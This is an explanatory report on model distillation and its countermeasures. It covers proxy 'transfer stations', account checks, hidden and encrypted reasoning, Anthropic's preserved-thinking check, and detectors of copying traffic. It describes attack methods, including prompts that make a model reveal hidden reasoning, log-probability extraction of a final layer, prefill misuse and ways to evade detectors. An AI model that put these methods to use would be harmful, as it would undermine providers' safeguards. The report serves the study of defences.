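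The accused companies have said little in detail. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected a later accusation that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. The ministry argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States.

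### Eleven requests a day

Dividing 16 million exchanges by 24,000 accounts gives about 667 exchanges per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted. The average account sent about 11 requests a day if they ran for 60 days, or about 22 if they ran for 30. A programmer with a coding agent could pass either figure before finishing one task, because the agent sends a new request at almost every step. Any rate limit low enough to stop the average account in these campaigns would therefore also stop many honest customers.

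Exchanges per account varied widely around the average. Anthropic said that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even with 900 accounts, that would be nearly 3,800 exchanges each, or 63 a day over the same 60 days. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave more figures in September 2026 and extended the accusations to Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table adds three of these, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

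| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | 60 (assumed) | 11 |
| Moonshot, requests from its own users | about 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 850 |

Some copiers evidently chose not to spread their requests thinly across accounts. Alibaba's accounts were very busy for one person typing, but they would not stand out among business customers, since a company that builds a product on Claude may send all its users' requests through a single account. In June 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported an early count of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-linked operators. By September, Anthropic's figure for May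 to July was over 151 million, more than nine times the February total for all three laboratories.

A developer can do better by looking at accounts together. Anthropic says it has built tools to find coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. These tools depend on the accounts having something in common, such as a payment card, an internet address or a style of prompt. A reseller that mixes many customers' requests makes all of these signals harder to use.

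### Transfer stations

The proxy services that Anthropic described are part of a much larger market. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that Anthropic and the White House both misread this market when they presented proxies as something a few laboratories had arranged for copying. She says that students, professors, hobbyists and software developers in China all use proxies, and that sellers advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. The Chinese name for such a service translates as "transfer station". Customers pay in Chinese currency and point their software at the station's server outside China, which forwards each request to Anthropic as if it came from a legitimate account and then passes the answer back.

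Separate businesses register accounts in bulk, rent out foreign phone numbers for the sign-up checks, and handle overseas payments. Most operators do only one or two of these jobs. If a developer shuts down one station, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian estimates that someone can set up a replacement within hours.

The stations often charge 70 to 90% less than Anthropic does. They save money by collecting the $5 of free credit on new accounts, buying other people's unused quota, and misusing discounts for students and companies. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Stations also split up flat-rate subscriptions, which charge a fixed monthly fee for usage up to a limit. Suppose a $200 plan allows usage that would cost $2,000 through the API. A reseller could divide it among several people at a fifth of the API price and collect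 $400. The developer would be serving $2,000 worth of tokens for $200, possibly at a loss. This is another reason to doubt that the money from copiers discouraged the developer from looking for them.

A 90% discount would cut a copier's bill for 16 million exchanges to between $64,000 and $800,000. But the copier might not get the model it paid for. Qian cites researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, who audited 17 proxies and found that many swapped in other models. Proxies selling "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, while Google's own API scored 83.82%. A laboratory that trained on such answers could unknowingly be learning from a weak model, so a serious copier has reason to run its own accounts or choose its reseller carefully. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax operated its own proxy service through an undisclosed shell company, according to Free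 Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that Qian's report draws largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. The discounts and advertisements are public, but the market's size and the share of it that serves copiers are unknown.

### Buying the conversations instead

Every request sent through a transfer station, and every answer, passes through the operator's server. A log of a programmer's session with Claude contains a real task, the agent's steps and often some sign of whether the result worked, which makes it valuable training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that operators use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. She could not verify that operators sell logs systematically or find out who buys them. She did find several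 datasets of Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning outputs, with no clear source, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

Anthropic's September report alleges that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. If so, SenseTime needed no accounts to get them. More generally, according to Tom's Hardware, a laboratory can buy logs of legitimate users' conversations from a service built on an American model.

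Account checks can't detect the resale of chat logs, even in principle. The customer's identity is real, the location is allowed, the card works, and the requests are ordinary. The resale happens after the answer arrives, where the developer can't see it. A developer can forbid resale in its terms, but it can't enforce them unless it learns that a sale happened. Copiers could already collect chats that people had posted on sites such as ShareGPT, and a market in logs adds longer and more recent ones.

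Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also used real people's requests. According to Infobae's account of the September report, Moonshot secretly sent some of its users' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they had come from Kimi. DeepSeek did something similar with people who used its models through certain outside tools. Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over fourteen days in July. This method would provide good prompts as well as answers. The prompts would reveal little about the copying, because real users wrote them for their own purposes, but the method still requires accounts, so a developer has some chance of catching it there.

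### What stricter checks cost

Developers responded by asking for more information about who their customers are. Anthropic already barred customers in China, but a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibited this by barring any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic mainly argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, but it also named distillation as a risk.

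The rule applies to every company with such an owner, whatever it uses Claude for. Tom's Hardware notes that many firms had built customer service and internal coding tools on Claude and now had to rebuild them on another model or look for a way around the rule. Within hours, the competitor Zhipu offered a kit for switching to its own model, with 20 million free tokens. Anthropic had not explained how it would enforce the rule through cloud companies that resell Claude around the world. Its February post later listed third-party clouds among the routes that proxy networks used.

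An ownership rule is most effective against companies that state truthfully who owns them, and a copier that uses false accounts is already willing to lie. The campaigns that Anthropic dated to May, June and July 2026 came well after the rule took effect, so it did not stop large-scale copying. It may have made copying more expensive or prevented some of it, but no published figures show whether it did.

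In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the three categories that fraudsters had exploited most. These customers may have little money or paperwork, so stricter checks probably burden them more than a large company. In April Anthropic began to require some users to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes users who say that Anthropic suspended them without warning. Many of them were in China, which broke the company's rules, but the signals used to detect them could also flag an honest traveller or someone using a private network at work. Anthropic's posts on distillation give no false-positive rate for these checks.

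Suppliers also adapted to the ID checks. Qian describes fake documents, deepfake video, and agents who recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the verification. The recruits may later find that someone has used their faces to open bank accounts or apply for loans. Qian reports using Claude in mainland China through a connection in Singapore without triggering an ID check.

Identity checks can still raise a copier's costs. If an account costs *K* dollars and lasts for *n* exchanges before the developer bans it, it adds *K*/*n* dollars to the price of each exchange. Qian mentions that black-market sellers charged under $30 for identities verified by iris scan on Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project. If *K* is $30 and *n* is 667, the average in the February campaigns, the account adds 4.5 cents per exchange. A 2,000-token answer costs 4 cents at $20 per million tokens, so the check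 would roughly double the copier's bill. But if the developer bans the account only after 43,000 exchanges, roughly Alibaba's average across 3,500 accounts, the account adds less than a tenth of a cent per exchange. Identity checks are therefore much more useful to a developer that finds copiers quickly.

### From the account to the answer

In 2025, developers largely protected accounts but left the knowledge in their models' answers exposed. This is less true now, mainly because of how they treat reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has made its models summarise their reasoning, which gives anyone copying them less to train on. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July 2026 that solving distillation is ultimately a technical question. Semafor reports that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to look for users who score its models' responses, try to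 extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. These methods concern how a customer uses the model, and could work even if the customer's account and billing details are valid.

Some evidence suggests that such protection changes what copiers do. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in September that Zhipu first targeted the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, found its defences harder to get past, and moved to the older Opus 4.6. But in the same report, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba and Moonshot extracted hidden reasoning during the summer. On 12 October, after those campaigns, Anthropic published its early estimate of a 90 to 99% cut in harvested data.

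Limits on what an answer contains still apply when someone resells the answer, an advantage that no check on customers has. A reseller can't sell a full reasoning trace that the customer never received, but it can sell the rest. A log of a coding session still contains the commands, edits and test results, because the programmer needed them to do the work.

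## Limiting what the interface reveals

Through an API, customers can give the model a role, give it tools, adjust how it picks words and, with some providers, see the probabilities of alternative words. Each option has honest uses but also gives a copier some information or control. A developer can remove an option for everyone without having to identify the copiers, but honest customers lose it too.

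| Channel | What customers use it for | What it gives a copier | What providers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Measuring how sure the model is | The teacher's preferences among tokens, and once some of its weights | OpenAI and Google tightened access in 2024 |
| Sampling controls | Making answers more varied or more predictable | Different answers to the same prompt, for filtering | Newer Claude models reject changes |
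| Prefill | Fixing the format of an answer | Control over how the model begins | Claude 4.6 and later models reject it |
| System prompt | Setting the model's role and rules | Control over the style and detail of thousands of answers | Still open, but Anthropic now ties reasoning to it |
| Tool calls | Letting the model search, run code or edit files | A record of how the model acts | Still visible; the newest Claude models choose for themselves when to call a tool |
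| Reasoning traces | Checking answers and continuing long tasks | The working behind an answer | Summaries, encryption or an empty field |

### How log-probabilities exposed part of a model

A business can use log-probabilities to decide when to trust a model, for instance by having a person check every insurance claim the model sorts with less than 90% confidence. Someone copying the model can use them to learn how often it would give each answer, which would otherwise take hundreds of samples to estimate. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that log-probabilities could also reveal some of a model's weights.

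The method depends on how a language model finishes each step. The model condenses the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, *h*, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get a score for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary:

*z* = *W* *h*

The log-probabilities are these scores minus the same constant for every token. Suppose *V* is 50,000 and *d* is 1,000. Each list of scores has 50,000 entries, but only 1,000 numbers determine them all. Someone who collects the lists from several thousand prompts will find that at most 1,000 are independent and the rest are mixtures of those. This reveals *d*, the width of the model. Standard algebra then recovers *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

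OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only a few of the likeliest tokens, which should have prevented this. But it also let customers raise or lower the score of any token, a feature for encouraging or banning particular words. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to work out the scores the API didn't normally show. They recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

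A final layer can't answer questions by itself, so the attack didn't copy a capability. But it showed that two options that are harmless separately can be unsafe when combined. Carlini and colleagues suggested several defences, including a ban on requests that used both options, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. A developer could withhold log-probabilities, but a customer who wanted to measure confidence would then have to ask the model how sure it was, or repeat the question and count how often each answer came up.

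### Controls that newer Claude models reject

Temperature sets how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens, and two related settings, top-p and top-k, restrict the choice to those tokens. Customers lower them to get consistent answers, such as when testing software, and raise them for variety. *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists the models that return an error if a customer changes any of the three, starting with Claude Opus 4.7. In the API version that Anthropic released on 21 October 2026, a request that includes any of them at all fails on every Claude model. This probably does little to hinder a copier, because the default settings still produce different answers to the same prompt, and the copier can keep the best one.

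Prefill lets a programmer start the model's answer with, for example, an opening bracket, so that the model continues with data in a fixed format. A copier could use it to start an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to begin, and prefill can also weaken defences that alter a model's answers. Customers can't force a tool call on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or the latest Fable and Mythos models either. For developers who relied on forced calls, Anthropic recommends other features that guarantee a format, so most of them probably lose more convenience than function.

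Anthropic doesn't say that it removed these controls to prevent copying. It may have had other reasons, perhaps to protect its text watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as Claude's. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark if the customer has changed the sampling settings.

### Four ways to handle reasoning

Providers have changed access to reasoning more than access to any other kind of output. Showing the full reasoning trace lets customers find the step where a calculation went wrong, but it also lets copiers train on every step. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 such traces to improve a student model substantially.

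A provider can show a summary instead. Anthropic has a different model write it, and no setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic says that the summary keeps the key ideas, and on an easy problem it may leave out very little. In one example, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, and the summary contains every division:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

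A student could learn the method from this. But a summary of long work on a hard problem has to leave out much more. It probably omits most of the failed attempts, which would help a student learn to recover from mistakes.

On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic withholds even the summary, leaving the field empty unless the customer's program asks for it. Anthropic says this gets the first words of the answer to the user sooner. It charges the same price either way.

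The model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, for instance after a tool returns a result. OpenAI and Anthropic send the customer an encrypted copy, which the customer's program sends back with the next request. This saves the provider from storing the reasoning on its own servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Encryption alone did not protect the reasoning, because the model has to receive it decrypted, and copiers found ways to make the model write it out.

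OpenAI has tested how much a copier gains from the exact reasoning trace. It trained copies of one student model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see, while another was given the exact reasoning. After fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training by reinforcement learning, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, it stayed ahead only when both students could use the most computing power tested, and the student trained on summaries did better when they had less.

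OpenAI concluded from an internal study that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. This supports hiding reasoning less strongly than the conclusion suggests, because the study covered only one field and a serious rival laboratory would do its own reinforcement learning anyway.

### How preserved thinking works

Anthropic responds to the weakness in encryption by tying each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Its support page *Preserved thinking* describes the system, which works roughly as follows.

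1. Claude reasons before it answers, and the API returns a thinking block. The readable part is a summary or nothing, and another field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form.
2. The customer's program adds the next message and sends back the whole conversation, including the system prompt, the list of tools and the thinking blocks.
3. The API checks that the system prompt, the tools and every message before each block are the same as when Claude produced it. Each block also records the one before it, so a program can remove the oldest blocks but can't take one out of the middle and keep the later ones.
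4. If everything matches, the server decrypts the reasoning and Claude continues with it in view. If something has changed, the API returns an error. The customer can choose to have it drop the affected blocks instead, and Claude then answers without them.
5. The API also checks whether the current model may read the block and, for some models, whether the same account created it. It drops a block that fails either test, without an error.

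The third step makes a block of Claude's reasoning unusable if the instructions change. Previously, a copier could take reasoning that Claude had produced under one set of instructions and present it again under instructions designed to make Claude reveal it.

Anthropic introduced the check gradually, as the table shows.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Accounts that must pass the context check | Only the account that created a block, or a linked one, can use it |
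|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | All | Yes |

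The rules also cover customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which matters because proxy networks had spread their traffic across those clouds. Anthropic says it began with new accounts because it sees most distillation-related abuse there. The exemption for older accounts may have made them more valuable to resellers. It still applies to the first four models in the table, but not to Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

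Tying blocks to accounts prevents a leaked transcript from exposing the private information in its hidden reasoning. It also makes it harder for a copier that loses an account to move its collected transcripts to a new one. Accounts within the same organisation are linked automatically, so colleagues can still share work.

The rule about models is meant to keep reasoning from advanced models away from less capable ones with weaker safeguards. On Anthropic's own API, a conversation that switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 keeps its earlier reasoning, but one that switches the other way loses it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's reasoning blocks, but no other model can.

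OpenAI has built something similar into GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its API links protected reasoning to the conversation before it, drops any reasoning that follows an edited message, and prevents older, less protected models from reading protected reasoning, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家. Anthropic returns an error by default, so a developer notices the problem at once. OpenAI's approach keeps the program running, but the model may lose some of its earlier reasoning without warning.

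### What honest programs have to change

Many ordinary programs edit the conversation history. For example, a coding assistant might put the current time in its system prompt. If Claude reasons about a failing test at 10:00 and the program sends the conversation back at 10:05 with the new time, every thinking block in it fails the check, even though nobody has tried to copy anything.

Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, which shares its title with the support page, lists other common causes of failure. Some programs add a reminder to each request and delete it from the next. Others add or remove tools partway through a session. A web address that points to the latest screenshot can also cause a failure, because the API compares the image itself with the earlier one.

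The most likely reason for a program to need changes is compaction, which means shortening a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. Programs often summarise the oldest messages and keep the recent ones word for word. The thinking blocks in the recent messages then fail because the summary has replaced the history that came before them.

For most of these edits, Anthropic offers an alternative that adds to the conversation without changing what came before. The coding assistant can keep its original system prompt and append a message with the new time. Similar messages can add or remove tools, and Anthropic's servers can do the compaction. A program that replaces the entire history with a summary and sends no old thinking blocks needs no change. Customers of Claude.ai and Claude Code don't have to do anything.

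A developer who doesn't want to rewrite a program can have the API drop the failing blocks. Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap. If Claude has to repeat 5,000 tokens of reasoning because it can't see the original, the request costs 10 cents more at Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens. For a company that sends 1,000 such requests a day, that adds $100 a day. Programs that leave their history unchanged may save money, since the API can reuse earlier processing more often.

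### The results that the companies report

Anthropic published its first figures on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens copiers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* adds that on some days the amount was too small for Anthropic to measure.

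Preserved thinking was one of several changes behind this. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three lines of defence. The first controls the movement of reasoning, and the second is a two-stage classifier, a program that recognises and blocks attempts to extract that reasoning. The third imposes bans, lower usage limits and charges for blocked requests on people who keep trying. CNN Chile links the fall to the introduction of the classifier. No published figure isolates the effect of preserved thinking, which then covered only new accounts on four models.

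Anthropic said the classifier's false-positive rate was below 0.1%, or fewer than one refusal per 1,000 legitimate requests. It called the system "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons".

The company also banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. But according to CNN Chile, Anthropic believes the proxy networks control hundreds of thousands. One laboratory tested the defences with 12,000 requests, each using a different trick.

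Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Opus 5.5's prices, a trillion tokens would be worth $4 million if they were all input and $20 million if all output. The actual value depends on the mix of models and discounts, which aren't in the press accounts.

All these figures come from Anthropic. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that they do not come from an independent audit, and that they count only reasoning taken from Anthropic's own platform, so copiers may have moved elsewhere. Zhipu, which did not immediately respond to Reuters, reportedly switched partly to another laboratory's model. Anthropic expects a permanent contest in which each side adapts to the other. It said that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round its defences, and Clubic reports that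 the company doesn't know how long they will hold.

On 20 November, OpenAI published tests in which six AI models tried to make its models reveal protected reasoning, adjusting their attempts based on the responses. OpenAI says that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

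A check on earlier context can't explain the second improvement, because an attack on the current request doesn't need to resend an old block. OpenAI also trained the models to refuse extraction and used classifiers on both requests and answers. As with Anthropic's figures, the contribution of the interface alone is unknown.

Even a low success rate may still matter, because a small number of traces can be useful. The table shows how many attempts a copier would need, on average, to get 1,000 traces at OpenAI's test rates.

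| Target | Success rate before | Attempts for 1,000 traces | Success rate after | Attempts for 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | about 1,900 | 0.2% | 500,000 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | about 4,400 | 0.9% | about 111,000 |

Anthropic attributed nearly 3 million exchanges in a single day to Alibaba, so a large campaign could make 111,000 attempts. But that many would be much easier to notice than 4,400, and many accounts might be shut down before they finished. The restrictions therefore help most when the developer also watches for repeated attempts.

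### What users and auditors lose

Hidden reasoning makes a model harder to check. A customer who gets a wrong answer may want to know whether the model misunderstood the question or made an error halfway through. A summary may show this, but the customer can't tell whether the summariser left out the important step. The customer also pays for every token of the full reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that the billed token count doesn't match the number of tokens the customer can see, so the customer has to trust the provider's count.

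Asking the model to explain itself has also become less reliable. Several recent Claude models may refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic tells developers to read the summary in the thinking block instead. Claude can still give an ordinary explanation of a result, but it may refuse to share its actual reasoning even with someone who only wants to check it.

Outside auditors face a bigger problem. The evidence that a model behaved well because it recognised a test might be a single sentence in a long trace, and a summariser that keeps only the main ideas could easily drop it. The auditor then has to get special access or rely on the developer's word. Fixed sampling settings are a smaller problem, as they prevent researchers from reducing the random variation between repeated runs. A developer could give approved auditors the full traces under an agreement,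 which would keep most of the protection while restoring some outside scrutiny.

### What a copier can still collect

All of these restrictions leave the answer visible. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that copiers either wanted good responses to train on directly or used Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Neither use requires seeing the model's hidden reasoning. A copier with its own reasoning model can also have that model attempt a problem many times, keep the attempts that reach the same result as the purchased answer, and train the student on the reasoning in those attempts instead of the teacher's.

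Agents reveal more than a final answer because many of their tools run on the customer's computer. To edit a file there, Claude has to send the customer's program the file's name and the new text. The provider can't use encryption to hide that instruction from the program, because the program has to read it to make the edit. The provider could hide more by running the tools on its own servers, but many customers want an agent to work with their own files and systems, and the provider would still have to deliver the finished work.

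Some models also write short progress notes for the person watching. In one example from Anthropic, Claude reports that a program never renews an expired login token, says it is about to edit a particular file to fix this, and then makes the edit. A customer needs this note to supervise the agent, and it gives anyone copying the model the diagnosis and plan along with the action. By default, the newest models return these notes as empty fields too, but any customer can turn them on.

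Hiding a model's reasoning probably protects some skills more than others. Jiang's experiment suggests that it protects mathematics much better than coding, and coding agents are among the products that copiers have targeted most.

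## Telling copying from ordinary use

A copier who can't get a model's reasoning can still collect its answers, code and tool calls, so a developer also has to look for customers who are doing this. It can examine single requests, all of one account's requests, or groups of accounts that seem to belong together. Each broader check finds copying that a narrower one misses, but it also picks up more honest customers whose use resembles copying.

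### What a single request can show

Some requests look improper by themselves. Anthropic reported that accounts it linked to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. A developer can train a classifier to recognise requests like this. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic had internal and external teams try to get past its two classifiers, then fixed the gaps they found.

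A copier who wants code or exam solutions can send ordinary programming tasks or exam questions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested whether two general methods for spotting unusual text could pick out copiers' queries one at a time. It measured how often each method scored a copier's query as more unusual than an honest one, where 50% is no better than guessing. DATE scored 49.5%. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of the normal ones, scored 70.1%. Both methods look for strange text, but the copying queries were ordinary encyclopedia sentences, reading-comprehension prompts and medical questions.

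### What an account's requests show together

An account's requests may cover an unusual mix of subjects even if each one looks normal. Liu, Guo and Dong built a detector that compares a window of 1,500 requests with past honest traffic. A small language model first turns each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. A function *k* then scores how close two embeddings are, from 1 if they are identical to nearly 0 if they are far apart. For a window *X* and a sample *Y* of honest requests, the detector calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

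MMD² = (average *k* within *X*) + (average *k* within *Y*) − 2 × (average *k* between *X* and *Y*)

If *X* and *Y* have the same mix of requests, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the average is instead 0.6 within *X*, 0.4 within *Y* and 0.4 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. It is above zero because the requests in *X* resemble one another more than they resemble honest traffic.

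The detector averages this score over 20 honest samples. It also compares honest samples with each other many times and sets the alarm level at the score that 95% of those comparisons fall below. It therefore needs no examples of copying, which is useful because a developer rarely knows how the next copier will write its prompts.

Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairings of honest queries with queries from four published copying methods. They also adapted several older detectors to the task, including PRADA and SEAT, which other researchers had designed for image models. The table gives the percentage of windows each detector flagged, by the share of copying queries in the window.

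| Detector | No copying | 5% copying | 10% copying | 25% copying | All copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

Under this formula, if a fraction *ρ* of the window is copying, the expected MMD² is *ρ*² times its value for a window of pure copying. Small shares are therefore hard to detect, since going from 10% to 5% cuts the expected score to a quarter. Random variation in the score is roughly inversely proportional to the window's size, so a developer needs about four times as many requests to detect half the share. In experiments on five of the pairings, the detector caught 4.8% of windows with 10% copying when each window had 100 requests, and 93.6% when it had 1,500.

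The 0.3% false-positive rate may not hold for honest customers with specialized traffic. The honest test windows came from the same datasets as the honest reference samples, so the rate measures how often the detector flags ordinary traffic because of chance differences. If a hospital's staff ask only medical questions, its traffic differs from a developer's general traffic by more than chance, and the detector could flag it every time.

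### Copying with ordinary questions

A larger team, again with Liu as lead author, included the MMD detector in its October 2026 benchmark of copying methods and defences. The team tested it on two copying methods that choose prompts differently. One expanded three initial questions into 498 templated questions and 499 follow-ups. The other took 1,000 prompts from a fixed pool, about four fifths of which came from real people's conversations with chatbots.

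The detectors examined the prompts in batches of 50. MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches of generated questions. MMD flagged none of the batches from the fixed pool, and SEAT and PRADA flagged one each. The false-positive rates mean little because they rest on only four batches of ordinary use, so PRADA's 25% rate was a single batch. The missed batches from the fixed pool are more informative because they contained only copying.

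Training on the fixed pool, the less visible method, did not consistently produce a weaker student. With one pair of teacher and student models, the student trained on the fixed pool averaged 61.1% on six tests, against 59.1% for the student trained on generated questions. With another pair, the fixed-pool student averaged 57.6% and the other 63.3%. This is a serious problem for detectors based on prompts, especially if copiers forward their own users' requests, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did.

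### Links between accounts

Even a copier with distinctive prompts can avoid filling a window of 1,500 requests by spreading requests across accounts. At 11 requests a day, the earlier estimate for an average account in the February campaigns, one account would take 136 days to fill a window. The developer has to combine accounts to see the pattern sooner. If it could link all 24,000 accounts, they would fill 176 windows a day.

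Payments, internet addresses, wording and timing can all link accounts. Anthropic thought DeepSeek synchronised traffic across its accounts to spread the work, making it faster, more reliable and harder to detect. A copier could use separate cards and connections and vary its timing, but managing thousands of accounts would then be less efficient. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which Anthropic said made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation.

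Accounts can also be linked for innocent reasons. Employees of one company may share a payment card, an office network and a set of prompts that a colleague wrote. Links are therefore most useful for deciding which requests to examine together, and the developer still needs evidence that the linked accounts are copying the model.

### Honest customers who look like copiers

Evaluators may be the hardest customers to tell from copiers. MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Running the whole test means sending more than nine windows of requests in nearly the same format, perhaps on the day a new model comes out, when copiers may also be busy. A developer can recognise questions from a public test, but copiers can send them too. Liu and colleagues' fixed pool included some questions from MMLU's training set.

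Makers of synthetic data resemble copiers even more closely. Suppose a shop has a model write 50,000 imaginary complaints, then uses them to train a small program that sorts its mail. That is distillation in the broad sense, but the program doesn't compete with the developer's products, so terms like OpenAI's may well allow it. Researchers who study how models reason can also look like copiers, because they may repeatedly ask for explanations. So can coding agents, which run for hours, send requests automatically and use the skills copiers most want.

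Copying often differs from ordinary use in what the customer does with the answers afterwards, which the developer can't observe. The developer could ask customers with unusual needs to identify themselves in advance. Anthropic has verification programmes that adjust its safeguards for some work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and a similar programme for evaluators and data makers might prevent many false alarms. It would also give copiers another type of customer to impersonate.

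### How much adapting costs a copier

In *RAPID*, a paper on protecting image generators, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors of this kind depend on assumptions about behaviour that a copier can manipulate. A copier can slow down, spread its requests over more accounts, draw prompts from public collections or mix them with ordinary traffic. The researchers consider detection valuable for monitoring but insufficient to prevent copying. They have a reason to favour this view, since they propose a competing defence that alters the images, but the results on the fixed pool support their objection.

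But adapting can make the copy worse. Liu, Guo and Dong modified a copying method to prefer queries that resembled honest traffic. The student had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, a task where guessing would get about half right. The change lowered the detection rate in windows with 5% copying from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the student's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. The detector still caught every window with at least 10% copying. The test covered one simple task and one copying method, and Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge that a stronger copier might do better.

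Mixing in ordinary traffic can also be expensive. A copier that wants 16 million answers has to send 320 million requests to keep copying at 5% of its traffic. At 4 cents per answer, that raises the bill from $640,000 to $12.8 million. But a copier hidden inside a proxy network doesn't pay for the ordinary requests, because the proxy's other customers send and pay for them.

A patient copier could also corrupt the reference data that a detector uses to define normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong tested this by adding copying queries to the honest reference data. When copying queries made up 1% of the data, the detector caught 31.0% of windows with 5% copying, down from 59.7%. At 5% contamination, it wrongly flagged 62.7% of honest windows because honest traffic no longer matched the mixture in the reference data. A developer that installs a detector after months of copying therefore can't simply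 use its recent traffic as the reference.

### Why an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

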